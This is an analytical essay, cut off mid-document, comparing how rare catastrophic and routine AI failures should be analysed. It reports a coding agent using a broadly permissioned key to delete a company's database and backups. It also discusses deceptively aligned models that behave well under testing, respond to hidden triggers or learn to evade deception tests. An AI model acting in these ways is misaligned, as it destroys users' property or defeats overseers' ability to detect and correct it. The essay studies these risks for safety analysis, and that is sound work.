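# Whether rare catastrophic failures and routine failures of AI systems need different methods of analysis

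## What the question is and the terms it needs

Machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. They often make mistakes that do little harm. A chatbot might give a wrong date, or a coding assistant, which writes and runs software for a user, might introduce a bug that the user fixes a minute later. The same systems could also, on rare occasions, do very great harm. They could destroy a company's records, crash a vehicle or, in the cases that worry some researchers most, act against human interests in ways that nobody can reverse. Developers have good tools for counting the frequent, minor mistakes, correcting them and counting again. Researchers disagree about whether those tools, and the theory behind them, also work for the rare and very harmful failures.

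The answer affects practical decisions. A company about to release a system has to judge how much testing is enough and what it can conclude from the results. A safety researcher has to judge whether experiments on small, harmless misbehaviour provide any evidence about disasters.

### Frequency and severity

A *routine failure* is common enough for developers to count in ordinary testing or use, and small enough for someone to repair afterwards. A *rare catastrophic failure* is one that testers seldom or never see, and whose harm is very large or impossible to undo. Both definitions combine frequency with *severity*, which is how much harm a failure does. A failure can also be common and severe, or rare and minor.

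| | Small, repairable harm | Very large or irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Common** | Routine failure: a coding assistant misspells a variable name, and the program will not run until the user corrects it | A diagnostic model overlooks a treatable cancer in one affected patient out of twenty |
| **Rare** | A coding assistant garbles a comment, but only in an obsolete programming language | Rare catastrophic failure: a coding assistant deletes a company's database together with its backups |

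The missed cancers are serious, but a trial with a few hundred affected patients would reveal them without special statistics. The garbled comments are hard to find, and nobody has much reason to look for them. So a failure is hard to measure when it is rare and hard to tolerate when it is severe. A database deletion is both rare and severe.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,001 real sessions with coding agents. An automated first pass marked 1,033 of them as possible failures, and a language model then helped to sort the failures it confirmed into 538 categories, an average of fewer than two sessions per category. A coarser sorting would give fewer and larger categories, but at this level of detail most kinds of failure are rare, and rarity alone doesn't show how harmful they are.

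Safety engineers grade severity on its own scale. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) adapts one from MIL-STD-882E, an American military standard for system safety. A "catastrophic" failure, the highest level, compromises the integrity of a whole process, and automated work has to stop. A "negligible" failure, the lowest level, is one that software can handle or defer. The level depends on a failure's consequences, not on how often it occurs.

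### What training optimises

To train a model, a developer needs a number that measures how wrong each output is. This number is the *loss*. For a model *h* and *m* training examples, each with an input *x* and a correct answer *y*, the training procedure adjusts *h* to make the average loss small:

$$R_{\text{emp}}(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(h(x_i), y_i)$$

Statisticians call the average error on the training examples the empirical risk, and minimising it *empirical risk minimisation*. The developer wants a low average error on future inputs. If the training examples are drawn independently from the same source as those inputs, the empirical risk approaches the true average error as the number of examples grows. The first and longest stage of training a large language model similarly reduces its average error in predicting the next fragment of text.

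Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, points out that a function may match its target closely on average and still behave poorly in regions of negligible probability. An input that occurs once in ten million times adds only one ten-millionth of its loss to the true average loss. If it never appeared in the training data, it adds nothing to the empirical average loss, so the training procedure gets no signal to correct the function's error on it.

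*Average-case performance* is how well a system does over typical inputs. *Worst-case performance* is how badly it can do on any input it might meet, however rare. Computer scientists have long judged conventional software by its worst case. Roughgarden's *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms* defines worst-case analysis as assessing an algorithm by its worst performance on any input of a given size. Mathematicians can often prove a bound on that performance for a sorting routine, but such proofs are much harder for a neural network that accepts any text, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of its possible inputs.

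Both standards assume that someone knows which inputs the system will meet. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs on which developers trained or tested a system and those it meets in use, as when a hospital adopts a diagnostic model that its makers trained on another hospital's patients. Zhao writes the average loss in use as the average loss on the training distribution plus an extra term for the change:

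$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P \to Q}(f)$$

Here *P* is the training distribution, *Q* is the distribution in use and *f* is the model. Ordinary learning theory bounds the first term on the right, but it can't bound the second without some assumption about how *P* and *Q* are related, such as that the mix of inputs changes while the right answer to each stays the same. Whether a failure is rare likewise depends on both the system and its surroundings. A failure that requires access to a live customer database has a frequency of zero in a test environment without one, however often it happens in use.

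### Tails

The *tail* of a probability distribution is its extreme end, where the rarest or largest values lie. Suppose that one failure in a thousand costs more than 10,000 dollars. If the tail shrinks exponentially, one failure in a million costs more than 20,000 dollars, one in a billion costs more than 30,000, and a loss of a million dollars is practically impossible. Suppose instead that doubling the size of a loss halves the probability of exceeding it. Then one failure in 2,000 costs more than 20,000 dollars, and one in 100,000 costs more than a million. This distribution has a *heavy tail*, one that shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. With a heavy tail, a few events can make up most of the total harm, so a record of many ordinary losses may be a poor guide to the total.

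Writers on AI safety also speak of a "long tail", often meaning rare inputs rather than large losses. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) uses the phrase in both ways. One of its examples is a stop sign, which a self-driving car may see tilted, half hidden, printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. Another is the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading systems overreacted to a market disturbance and erased about a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. The stop signs are rare inputs, most of which a car may handle without harm, while the crash was an unusually large loss. Showing that a system meets many strange inputs therefore does not show that its losses have a heavy tail.

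### An invented example

Consider an imaginary coding assistant with two ways of failing. On 2% of tasks it makes an error that costs 5 dollars to put right. Once in ten million tasks it deletes data worth 2 million dollars. The expected loss from each is its probability times its cost:

- small errors: 0.02 × 5 dollars = 10 cents a task
- deletions: 0.0000001 × 2,000,000 dollars = 20 cents a task

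Two thirds of the expected harm thus comes from an event that hardly any user will see. The assistant's makers now test it on 10,000 tasks. They see about 200 small errors, enough to estimate the 10 cents closely. The chance that they see no deletion is (1 − 0.0000001)^10,000, or about 99.9%, and in that case they conclude that the assistant costs its users 10 cents a task when the true figure is 30. In about one test in a thousand they see a deletion, and the measured average jumps to about 200 dollars a task, which is also far from the true figure. They would need to test about 30 million tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one deletion.

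The error can also mislead the makers when they try to improve the product. Suppose they give the assistant wider access to its users' systems, which halves the rate of small errors but doubles the rate of deletions. Their test will almost certainly show the loss falling from 10 cents to 5, although the true loss will have risen from 30 cents to 45.

(The example does not have a heavy tail in the strict sense, since no loss in it exceeds 2 million dollars. One rare event dominates the total all the same.)

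Whether 20 cents is the right way to express the danger depends on who bears it. A large insurer can treat the deletion as a cost and charge for it. A small firm that the deletion would bankrupt cannot offset that loss with the cents that other users save. Paul Christiano's *Learning with Catastrophes* (2016) defines a catastrophe as an event that people are unwilling to let happen even once. It judges a learning algorithm separately on the probability of a catastrophe and on the reward the algorithm earns if none occurs, so better everyday performance cannot make up for a higher probability of catastrophe.

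A real incident resembles the invented one. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. It did so with a single call to the company's cloud provider. The story rests on the account of the company's founder, Jer Crane. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy in which programmers try out changes, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It then used a digital key that the company had intended for a narrow purpose but that carried broad permissions. The provider's system required no confirmation, and the backups were on the same storage volume as the data.

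### What "different methods" can mean

People who say that catastrophes need different methods may be talking about statistics, about causes or about remedies.

Counting is enough to estimate how often the 5-dollar error occurs, but an analyst has to estimate the chance of the deletion without having seen it in any test. One approach is extreme value theory, which extrapolates from the largest values in a sample to larger ones. Li and colleagues instead put an upper bound on the total probability that the next session will contain a kind of failure not seen before, such as a deleted database. But their method scores each session only as 1 or 0, according to whether it contains a new kind of failure, so an undiscovered deletion counts the same as an undiscovered spelling mistake. A developer could therefore meet a strict limit on new failures and still know little about the expected damage.

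A claim about causes is a claim about why the system failed. The PocketOS agent appears to have made an unchecked assumption about what its key would do, a kind of slip that coding agents also make in harmless settings. With a key that had narrower permissions, the same slip might have produced an error message. If so, the fault in the model was routine and the surroundings made it catastrophic. The agent's later explanation supports this reading, but a model's account of its past behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it. Other catastrophes could have causes that ordinary slips do not share. For example, a model might behave well during tests because it recognised them as tests and then act differently in use, and studying minor errors such as typos would not reveal this.

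Developers can deal with a routine failure after it happens by correcting the output and retraining the model on the correction. Retraining can't restore a deleted database, so the owner needs protection beforehand, such as a key with narrow permissions, a confirmation step, and backups stored elsewhere.

A failure can need one of these without needing the others. On the reading above, the PocketOS deletion called for a different remedy but no new theory of cause. The missed cancers in the table need to be prevented, but ordinary counting can measure them. If a model concealed its aims during tests, that would be a distinct cause, but narrow permissions might limit the damage from both concealment and ordinary mistakes. Much of the disagreement in this field is easier to judge once it is clear which kind of difference a writer is claiming.

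### Varshney's two types of application

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), by the IBM researcher Kush Varshney, is an early statement of the issue. It starts with a definition from general safety engineering, in which safety is the reduction of both risk and uncertainty about harmful events. An unwanted outcome counts as harmful only if the loss it causes passes some threshold. Risk is the expected loss when the probabilities are known, and uncertainty means not knowing the probabilities.

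He argued that empirical risk minimisation deals only with risk. The training examples may come from a different distribution than the later inputs. Even when the distributions match, the training set may have no examples from regions where inputs are rare, so the model's behaviour there depends on the learning method's built-in biases rather than on evidence. A system that makes only a few decisions may also, by chance, do much worse than its long-run average. The usual loss measures the distance between a prediction and the right answer, which may not correspond to any harm to people.

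Varshney used this to divide applications into two types. In Type B, errors matter little and data are plentiful. Examples are a streaming service choosing how far to compress a few seconds of video, a web portal choosing its top story, and a program identifying speech sounds. A portal can train on billions of data points and check its average performance on millions of clicks, so minimising average loss is enough. In Type A, a prediction can change someone's life, as in medical diagnosis, loan approval or prison sentencing. The training data often represent later cases poorly, and the system may make few predictions in all. He held that Type A applications need further measures, including models that people can interpret, training objectives that guard against the maximum error, and a "reject option" by which the system hands unfamiliar cases to a person.

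Varshney saw no reason in principle why high stakes and poor data should go together, but found that in practice they did. General-purpose assistants have since made that link weaker. A coding assistant handles a huge number of tasks, like a Type B system, but any one of them may involve a live database and so have the high stakes of Type A. His distinction between applications now often applies to different failures of a single product. Type A also covers more than rare catastrophes, since a court or a bank can make grave errors every day. Varshney also argued that a low average loss is good evidence of safety only where errors do little harm and data is ample, and that argument still holds.

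### Three positions

Some researchers hold that rare catastrophic failures need separate analysis because they may account for most of the harm while leaving little or no trace in ordinary tests. Others hold that one account covers both, because large failures have the same causes as small ones, and the small ones are the best available evidence about the large. A third view separates the two only where certain assumptions hold. For example, *Low Stakes Alignment* (Christiano, 2021) divides the problem of making AI systems act as people intend into handling catastrophes and handling low-stakes situations, where a few decisions alone never matter much.

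## The case for separate methods

Four arguments from different fields support the view that rare catastrophic failures need separate analysis. Some concern how to measure these failures, and others concern their causes or how to prevent them.

### The arithmetic of testing

Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and that each use is independent of the rest. The chance that *n* tests in a row show no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tester who has just seen *n* clean tests can ask how large *p* could be before such a clean run would be surprising. If "surprising" means a chance below 5%, the limit is the value of *p* for which

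$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statisticians' *rule of three*, a system with no failures in *n* independent trials has a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on its failure rate.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If people use the system a billion times, as many as 300,000 failures would be consistent with the test results. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but nobody can learn that from the tests. The same arithmetic gives the 30 million tests that the makers of the imaginary coding assistant needed. The bound holds only if the tests resemble real use and someone notices every failure.

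Aviation engineers faced this problem before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test systems such as flight controls. They assumed a required failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, or an average of ten billion hours between failures. Running one copy of the system until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut that to 114 years, but developers could rarely afford to test more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

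Testing still takes too long when engineers repair faults as they find them. Engineers can plot how the failure rate falls as they remove bugs and extend the curve to predict the rate after further repairs. In one program from an earlier experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the curve and found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of running time. For the six programs in the experiment, the corresponding time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

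Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but that engineers can test quickly. If a system handles one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, about 1.3 years of testing would be enough. Chatbots and coding assistants have a similar advantage, since a developer can run thousands of copies in parallel. But Butler and Finelli also observed that a tester has to decide whether each answer is correct, which can take much longer than producing it.

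Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined failure records and found diminishing returns from finding and repairing faults. In one command-and-control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. Engineers find and remove the faults that cause frequent errors first, so each later repair brings a smaller improvement and the next fault takes longer to find. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults would each have caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new and worse fault, and engineers must run the software for a long time again to gain confidence that it hasn't.

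Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that even if aircraft meet the requirement of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that safety claims about systems that could do great harm need orders of magnitude more confidence than claims about everyday systems, and that everyday techniques do not scale up to the rigour this requires. Using the best ordinary practices and trying harder is not enough, they write, because "critical systems require different methods of development and justification". For components that use machine learning, engineers currently have to rely on random testing, robustness checks and red-teaming (in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour). Bloomfield and Rushby think these methods provide very low confidence.

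The best reply is that nobody relies on tests alone. Airliners enter service without a million years of testing, and their safety record is good. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify its systems against their safety requirements. Engineers achieved this mainly with code reviews, automated code analysis and testing, but they also knew how the software worked and had experience with earlier designs. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) explain that good design practice is evidence about a program's "probability of perfection", the probability that it has no relevant faults at all, but is not direct evidence for any particular failure rate above zero.

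A suitable design can make that kind of evidence very useful. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that the structure of a system can lead to a simple formula for an assessor's confidence in it. Imagine a coding assistant that can act only through a guard, a short program that blocks any command to delete a database. Tests suggest that the assistant issues such a command at most 3 times in 10,000. Engineers read the whole guard and judge that there is a 1% chance that it contains a fault. They assume the worst, that a faulty guard never blocks anything. The chance of a deletion on any one task is then at most about

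$$0.0003 \times 0.01 = 0.000003$$

or 3 in a million, which is a hundred times lower than the tests alone could show.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify confidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. They took a small part of an argument that an AI system could not help people carry out cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold, so 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993^7 is about 0.95). They expected this to be very hard to achieve, especially for judgements about future events, although several independent arguments for the same claim might help. Littlewood and Strigini likewise concluded in 2011 that their basic message still held. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible,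 but engineers then had to worry about whether the simulation and the method of judging the test results were correct.

A guard against deletions is also an easy case, because a program can recognise a deletion command, but engineers can't write a short rule that recognises every harmful plan. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* argues that mathematical verification is manageable only if engineers design a system with verification in mind, but nobody designs the inside of a neural network that way.

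Design evidence can therefore sometimes demonstrate a very low failure rate. But anyone who relies on it has accepted that counting failures is not enough, which is the conclusion of the argument from arithmetic. That argument is narrower than its advocates sometimes suggest, because it depends on how rare a failure is. It would apply equally to a garbled comment that appears once in a billion tasks. Severity matters because it determines how low a failure rate people will demand. If they can tolerate one failure in a thousand uses, 3,000 tests without a failure are enough.

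### What average-case training leaves open

Because rare inputs hardly affect a model's average loss, training does little to constrain its behaviour on them. A comparison of two models shows how little. Suppose that models *f* and *g* give the same outputs except on a set of inputs whose total probability is *ε*, and that no single loss is below zero or above *L*<sub>max</sub>. Their average losses then satisfy

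$$|R(f) - R(g)| \le \varepsilon \, L_{\max}$$

Suppose two models, *f* and *g*, differ on only one in a trillion inputs. A training set of a billion independent examples has a 99.9% chance of containing none of those inputs. If it contains none, *f* and *g* have the same training loss, even if *f* is harmless on the missing inputs and *g* is disastrous. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) lists low-probability risks among the things that empirical risk minimisation estimates badly, along with behaviour on new kinds of input and cases in which a model gives an answer for an unexpected reason.

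The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* presents a thought experiment about a powerful engineering assistant, *M*, which takes a project description *x* and suggests an action *M*(*x*). Its developers want it never to suggest anything that would cause large-scale harm, such as a step towards a doomsday device. The paper uses "catastrophic" only for behaviour that must never occur. The group does not count a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian as catastrophic in this sense, though it is plainly bad.

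The developers also have a detector, *C*, which returns 1 if an action is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. They can afford to use it during training, but not to check every suggestion afterwards. They want to know

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\,C(M(x)) = 1\,\big]$$

the probability that *M* suggests a catastrophic action when the project descriptions come from a distribution *D*.

The usual way to reduce this probability is *adversarial training*. A red team searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, and the developers train the model until it no longer misbehaves on them. The Alignment Research Center gives three reasons why a catastrophic failure could survive this training. Ordinary users may come across inputs that the red team never considered. Attackers may search with more resources than the red team had, and people often find ways round a model's safeguards soon after its release.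 An intelligent system might deliberately behave well whenever it suspects it is in training. The group calls a system *deceptively aligned* if it has harmful aims and pretends to be harmless.

Such a system might wait for a trigger. In one of the group's examples, the trigger is the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that the system expects someone to solve eventually. The red team doesn't have the solution, so it can't write the input that would expose the system. It can find other bad inputs and the developers can train on them, but the system may still respond to the trigger exactly as before, even as it passes more tests.

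A failure can also go unseen in training without needing any trigger, because a system usually spends much more time in use than in training. Suppose that *M* suggests a catastrophic action on one task in ten billion, at random. It has a 99% chance of never doing so over 100 million training tasks, but on average it will do so ten times over 100 billion tasks in use.

The reply is that the inequality above shows that the training data can't distinguish *f* from *g*, but not that training will produce *g*. A neural network uses the same parameters for all its inputs, so what it learns from common cases affects what it does in rare ones. That is why a language model can answer questions that nobody has asked before. A model that is helpful except when it sees the solution to a particular puzzle seems more complicated than one that is always helpful, and there is no obvious reason why ordinary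 training would favour the more complicated model. As Varshney points out, built-in biases determine what a model does where data are missing, but those biases may be benign.

The Alignment Research Center argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for an AI system to take at random. It expects the danger to come from systems that sometimes decide to cause harm. If that is right, studying routine failures would reveal little about catastrophic ones.

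The claim is plausible for doomsday devices but less so for smaller disasters. The agent that deleted PocketOS's production data and backups needed only one call to the company's cloud provider. How complex a catastrophic action has to be depends on what a system can access, and an assistant with broad permissions can do great damage through a simple mistake. Average-case training gives weak protection against both accidents of this kind and deliberate concealment, but only concealment needs a separate theory of causes. The thought experiment shows that concealment could defeat adversarial training, but not how often training produces systems that conceal anything.

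It also assumes a detector that nobody yet knows how to build. The group's default plan is to have a weaker, trusted model examine the stronger one's suggestions, with more time and the chance to ask questions. If the stronger model could identify harmful actions that the weaker one could never recognise, it could choose those. The group hopes to estimate the probability of catastrophe from a network's internal structure, without finding a bad input, though this approach had not yet outperformed existing sampling methods in its experiments.

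### Many unlike rare cases

*What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an online essay, argues that developers can't rely on repairing each failure after it appears when most of the harm lies in rare events. Its first example is a fire insurer with a monthly income of 2.5 million dollars. The insurer receives a claim of around *N* million dollars every *N*^1.5 months, so claims of around 5 million arrive about once a year and claims of around 25 million about once a decade. After each big fire, it finds a way to prevent that sort of fire in future. But fires of different sizes tend to have different causes, so the insurer can eliminate 95% of its fires and still face the ones that will bankrupt it.

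The essay concludes that the insurer's expected loss is infinite both before and after these improvements. This is correct if *N*^1.5 months is the average wait for a claim within about a million dollars of *N* million. If it is the wait for a claim of *N* million *or more*, which is how people usually state such figures, the expected loss is finite, at about 3 million dollars a month if the smallest monthly total is one million. Several readers objected instead that an insurer can never owe more than its policy limits. The essay's author agreed that most real losses have an upper limit, with threats to human survival as the main exception, and said that the usual difficulty is the combined frequency of many unrelated rare events.

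This revised argument is about rare inputs and circumstances, and it doesn't require losses to be heavy-tailed. The essay gives the example of a self-driving car with 100 subsystems, any six of which can interact to cause a new kind of problem. It counts 100^6, or a trillion, places where problems can occur, but this figure counts the same six subsystems again each time they are listed in a different order. There are about 1.2 billion distinct groups of six. If each group had one problem, a team that fixed a thousand problems a day would need more than 3,000 years to fix them all.

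Studies of real systems have found a variety of rare failures. Littlewood and Strigini reported that a large share of software faults each cause errors extremely rarely. Li and colleagues found that most kinds of failure in the coding sessions they studied were also rare. Neither finding shows how much harm the rare kinds do in total.

One reader of *What’s Hard About Long Tails?* replied that a large number of possible failures "doesn’t make them likely, just numerous". A billion interactions that each cause an accident once in 10^20 trips would together add almost no risk. The reader said that cars that are safe on 99% of trips fail in simpler ways, such as mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for one riding it.

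Another reply is that different failures may have a common safeguard. In the discussion, the essay's author gave the example of the human driver's rule "don't hit things", which works even when the driver can't tell exactly what the thing is. A driver brakes for a fallen sofa or a loose horse without having practised on either. Such a rule can prevent thousands of accidents that arise in different ways, so engineers don't have to address them one by one. Training can have a similar effect in a neural network, because changing its parameters to correct one answer also changes its answers to other inputs. Some of those answers may get worse, so a learned system needs fresh tests after a repair.

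Large technology companies offer a practical counterexample, because they build very complex software by releasing it with bugs and fixing the bugs that appear. According to the essay, however, this software remains full of bugs, which its users can tolerate. If even one bug in a hundred had killed somebody, the companies would not have survived the lawsuits. The essay also describes the trading firm Knight Capital, which released faulty software in August 2012 that ran for about 45 minutes and put an end to the company. The error came from the way the firm installed the software, which its tests did not cover.

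The two sides nearly agreed that fixing problems as they appear can be enough if a product becomes useful and safe at a modest failure rate, and that the necessary rate varies by field. The essay is most persuasive for fields where the tolerable rate is extremely low and no general safeguard exists. Developers in such a field would need a different remedy, but the failures might still come from ordinary mistakes.

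Another reader noticed a further problem. The essay says that preventing medium-sized fires makes matters worse because it removes the "warning bells" for the largest. But medium-sized fires can warn of the largest only if their causes are related, in which case measures against one may help against the other. Someone who argues that rare failures are all unlike therefore cannot also treat smaller failures as evidence of what is coming.

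For advanced AI, one participant suggested that the problem might partly solve itself. An AI system would have no earlier catastrophe to learn from, so a system able to cause one would have to be very good at dealing with new situations, and should therefore handle unusual cases well in general. The same participant also gave a counterargument: a system's competence might carry over to new situations while its intended aims did not. The essay's author thought this roughly right. The hidden trigger raised the same question of what training makes a model do in situations the training data don't cover.

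### How mature industries treat disasters

Industries that handle dangerous materials have had to decide how to treat disasters and everyday faults. In December 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which opposes building superhuman AI until people know how to do it safely, published a former ExxonMobil engineer's review of AI development, *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*. The review describes how refineries assess risk and argues that AI companies fall far short of that standard.

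Assessors at a refinery list the things that could go wrong within a year. They estimate the probability of each to the nearest power of ten and put its consequences into a category, such as first aid, hospital treatment, long-term disability or death. They then place each one on a *risk matrix*, a grid with probability along one side and consequence along the other. The company handles purely financial risks by looking for the improvements that save the most for their cost, but it sets a limit on risks to people. The highest risk that well-run companies routinely accept from any one source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a single death.

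If an accident might kill hundreds or thousands of people, assessors do longer, more detailed studies, require several redundant layers of protection, and plot the results on an extended version of the matrix. A mature industry will not begin an operation if it can't guarantee the required safety. The engineer notes that AI experts in a 2023 survey gave median estimates of 5% or 10% for the chance of human extinction from AI, depending on the wording. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. The engineer warns against taking the comparison too literally, because the survey figure covers a whole field over many years and doesn't account for the benefits of AI.

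Much of this looks like an extension of the same method. The extended matrix has the same two sides, and a longer study with more layers of protection differs only in degree from a short study with one. The limit on acceptable risk already applies to a single death, so the decision rule changes between financial losses and harm to people, not between routine failures and catastrophes. Flight software seems to fit this pattern too, since Bloomfield and Rushby call the verification methods behind its good record "quite elementary", though slow and expensive.

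Probability estimates for rare catastrophes have a different source from those for routine failures. An assessor can estimate how often steam scalds a worker by counting past injuries, but there is no comparable record of refineries poisoning nearby cities, so the assessor has to calculate that probability from the parts of the system. If three barriers each fail once in a hundred times, and they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million times. This kind of calculation can produce probabilities too low for any test to measure, but it may be badly wrong if the barriers are not independent. Butler and Finelli challenged the assumption of independence for critical systems that run several separately written versions of a program, because engineers can't confirm it by experiment at such low failure rates.

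Critical-systems engineers also look for faults that testing against a specification cannot reveal. Bloomfield and Rushby say that all modern aircraft failures have come from mistakes in deciding what the system must do to be safe. They cite the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with the danger of a fault in a single sensor that measures the wing's angle to the oncoming air. More testing against the specification would not have fixed this, because the specification itself overlooked the hazard. Engineers need to search for hazards separately, which Bloomfield and Rushby count among the hardest and most failure-prone parts of the work.

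MIRI's reviewer also distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A driver notices a flat tyre at once, but may not discover that the spare is flat until it is needed. In a refinery, a rarely used valve may stick open without anyone noticing, and then fail to cut off the fuel to a malfunctioning furnace. The mechanical cause may be ordinary, but the failure is dangerous because nobody sees it in time to repair it. The remedy is to inspect the valve before an emergency. The reviewer fears that AI developers could create hidden failures by training a model to pass tests for deception, since the model might learn to recognise the tests and deceive more skilfully. Some writers add that developers may get no second attempt with the first truly dangerous system.

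These practices justify using different evidence and remedies for disasters, but they do not show that disasters have different causes from routine failures. A stuck valve, for example, can lead to either a costly shutdown or a deadly fire.

Bloomfield and Rushby hold that critical systems need different methods, but they do not propose that developers study catastrophes in isolation. They criticise the safety commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit for concentrating on existential risks from malicious users, and point out that minor risks may become intolerable when an AI system repeats them on a vast scale. They want developers to analyse hazards in a representative range of applications, using the same eight-step process that engineers use for aircraft, and to demand more confidence where more is at stake.

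AI developers can copy the process more easily than they can supply the information it needs. Assessors in older industries usually have years or decades of accident data and detailed causal models of their plants. MIRI's reviewer writes that AI companies "have benchmarks". An AI developer could draw up the extended matrix but would have no sound basis for deciding which row or column a catastrophe belongs in.

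## The case for a single account, and the record of industrial accidents

Many safety engineers think disasters and everyday failures come from the same weaknesses. On this view, a company that gives a program too much access, ignores the program's errors and never tests its own backups will have many small losses and eventually a large one. If the company fixes those weaknesses while the losses are small, it prevents the large loss too.

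In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this view to AI. (The AUC, or area under the curve, is a common score for a model's accuracy.) They argue that people knew of the hazards before disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, but social, political and economic pressures kept them from acting. They therefore reject the idea that these were freak accidents. They see similar conditions in the technology industry, including constant rush, weak internal controls and a reluctance to hear bad news. They want developers to manage organisations as well as technology, to prevent "both everyday misbehavior and large-scale crises".

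People who hold this position make a claim about causes and draw a conclusion about prevention from it. Some also claim that the number of large failures to expect can be estimated from the number of small ones. Any of these could be true without the others, and older industries have kept records long enough to test them.

### Accidents as failures of control

The engineer Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, describes an accident as a loss of control over a process. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) explains how her work applies to AI. In her account, a controller may be a person, a program or both. It needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it and a model of how it behaves. Accidents often happen when that model doesn't match the process. The controller may then take an unsafe action, omit a necessary one, act at the wrong time, or stop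 too soon or too late.

The deletion of PocketOS's database fits this description. The coding agent apparently had a wrong model of what its key could do, and nothing in the cloud provider's system corrected it.

Leveson distinguishes an accident from a *hazard*, a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. At PocketOS, the hazard was the agent's access to a key that could delete both the data and the backups. An inspector could have found this hazard before anything went wrong, without knowing how often agents delete data by mistake. A rare accident can therefore have a cause that is present and visible every day.

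A main lesson of Leveson's work on system safety is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, illustrates both points. Aviation weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but pilots can still fly safely because they receive fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. An accurate face-recognition system can do grave harm when officials use it to persecute a group. System-safety writers see the common cause of failures as weak control over the whole system, including its users and managers, and a developer could halve a model's error rate without fixing that weakness.

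Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, likewise warns that it can be hard to tell how any single failure relates to an accident. Machine parts wear out at random but at measurable rates, whereas software fails because of faults in its design, which only a design change will remove. Khlaaf therefore wants developers to specify an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a system should work properly, and to look for hazards within it. A general-purpose model without such limits has too many uses to assess.

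Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. For many safety-critical uses, he recommends simpler models or other solutions that engineers can analyse. The single account can therefore lead to the conclusion that people should not use a system at all.

Two fatal car crashes show how the account works in practice. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, describe how an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian. Uber was still developing the car and expected such failures, so it employed a driver to take over when they happened. The driver was looking at her phone. Managers could review drivers' behavior after their trips but rarely did. In the other crash, near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing the road. The car had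 no effective way to make sure its driver paid attention.

Raji and Dobbe write that American investigators named Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as the official cause of the Tempe crash. Dobbe later wrote, more precisely, that the investigators identified the driver's role as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes that resulted from its safety culture.

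Distraction on an uneventful trip is a routine failure, and Uber had the means to count it. If managers had checked for it and acted, they might have prevented the death without any theory of catastrophes. The case is good evidence that routine failures can lead to catastrophe, but it can't show how often they do. Someone who starts from a disaster and works backwards will nearly always find neglected warnings. Kroll and colleagues say that the preconditions of disaster are widespread in the information technology sector. If so, most companies with those preconditions have not had a disaster, and no one can tell from the preconditions alone which company will.

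### Normal accidents

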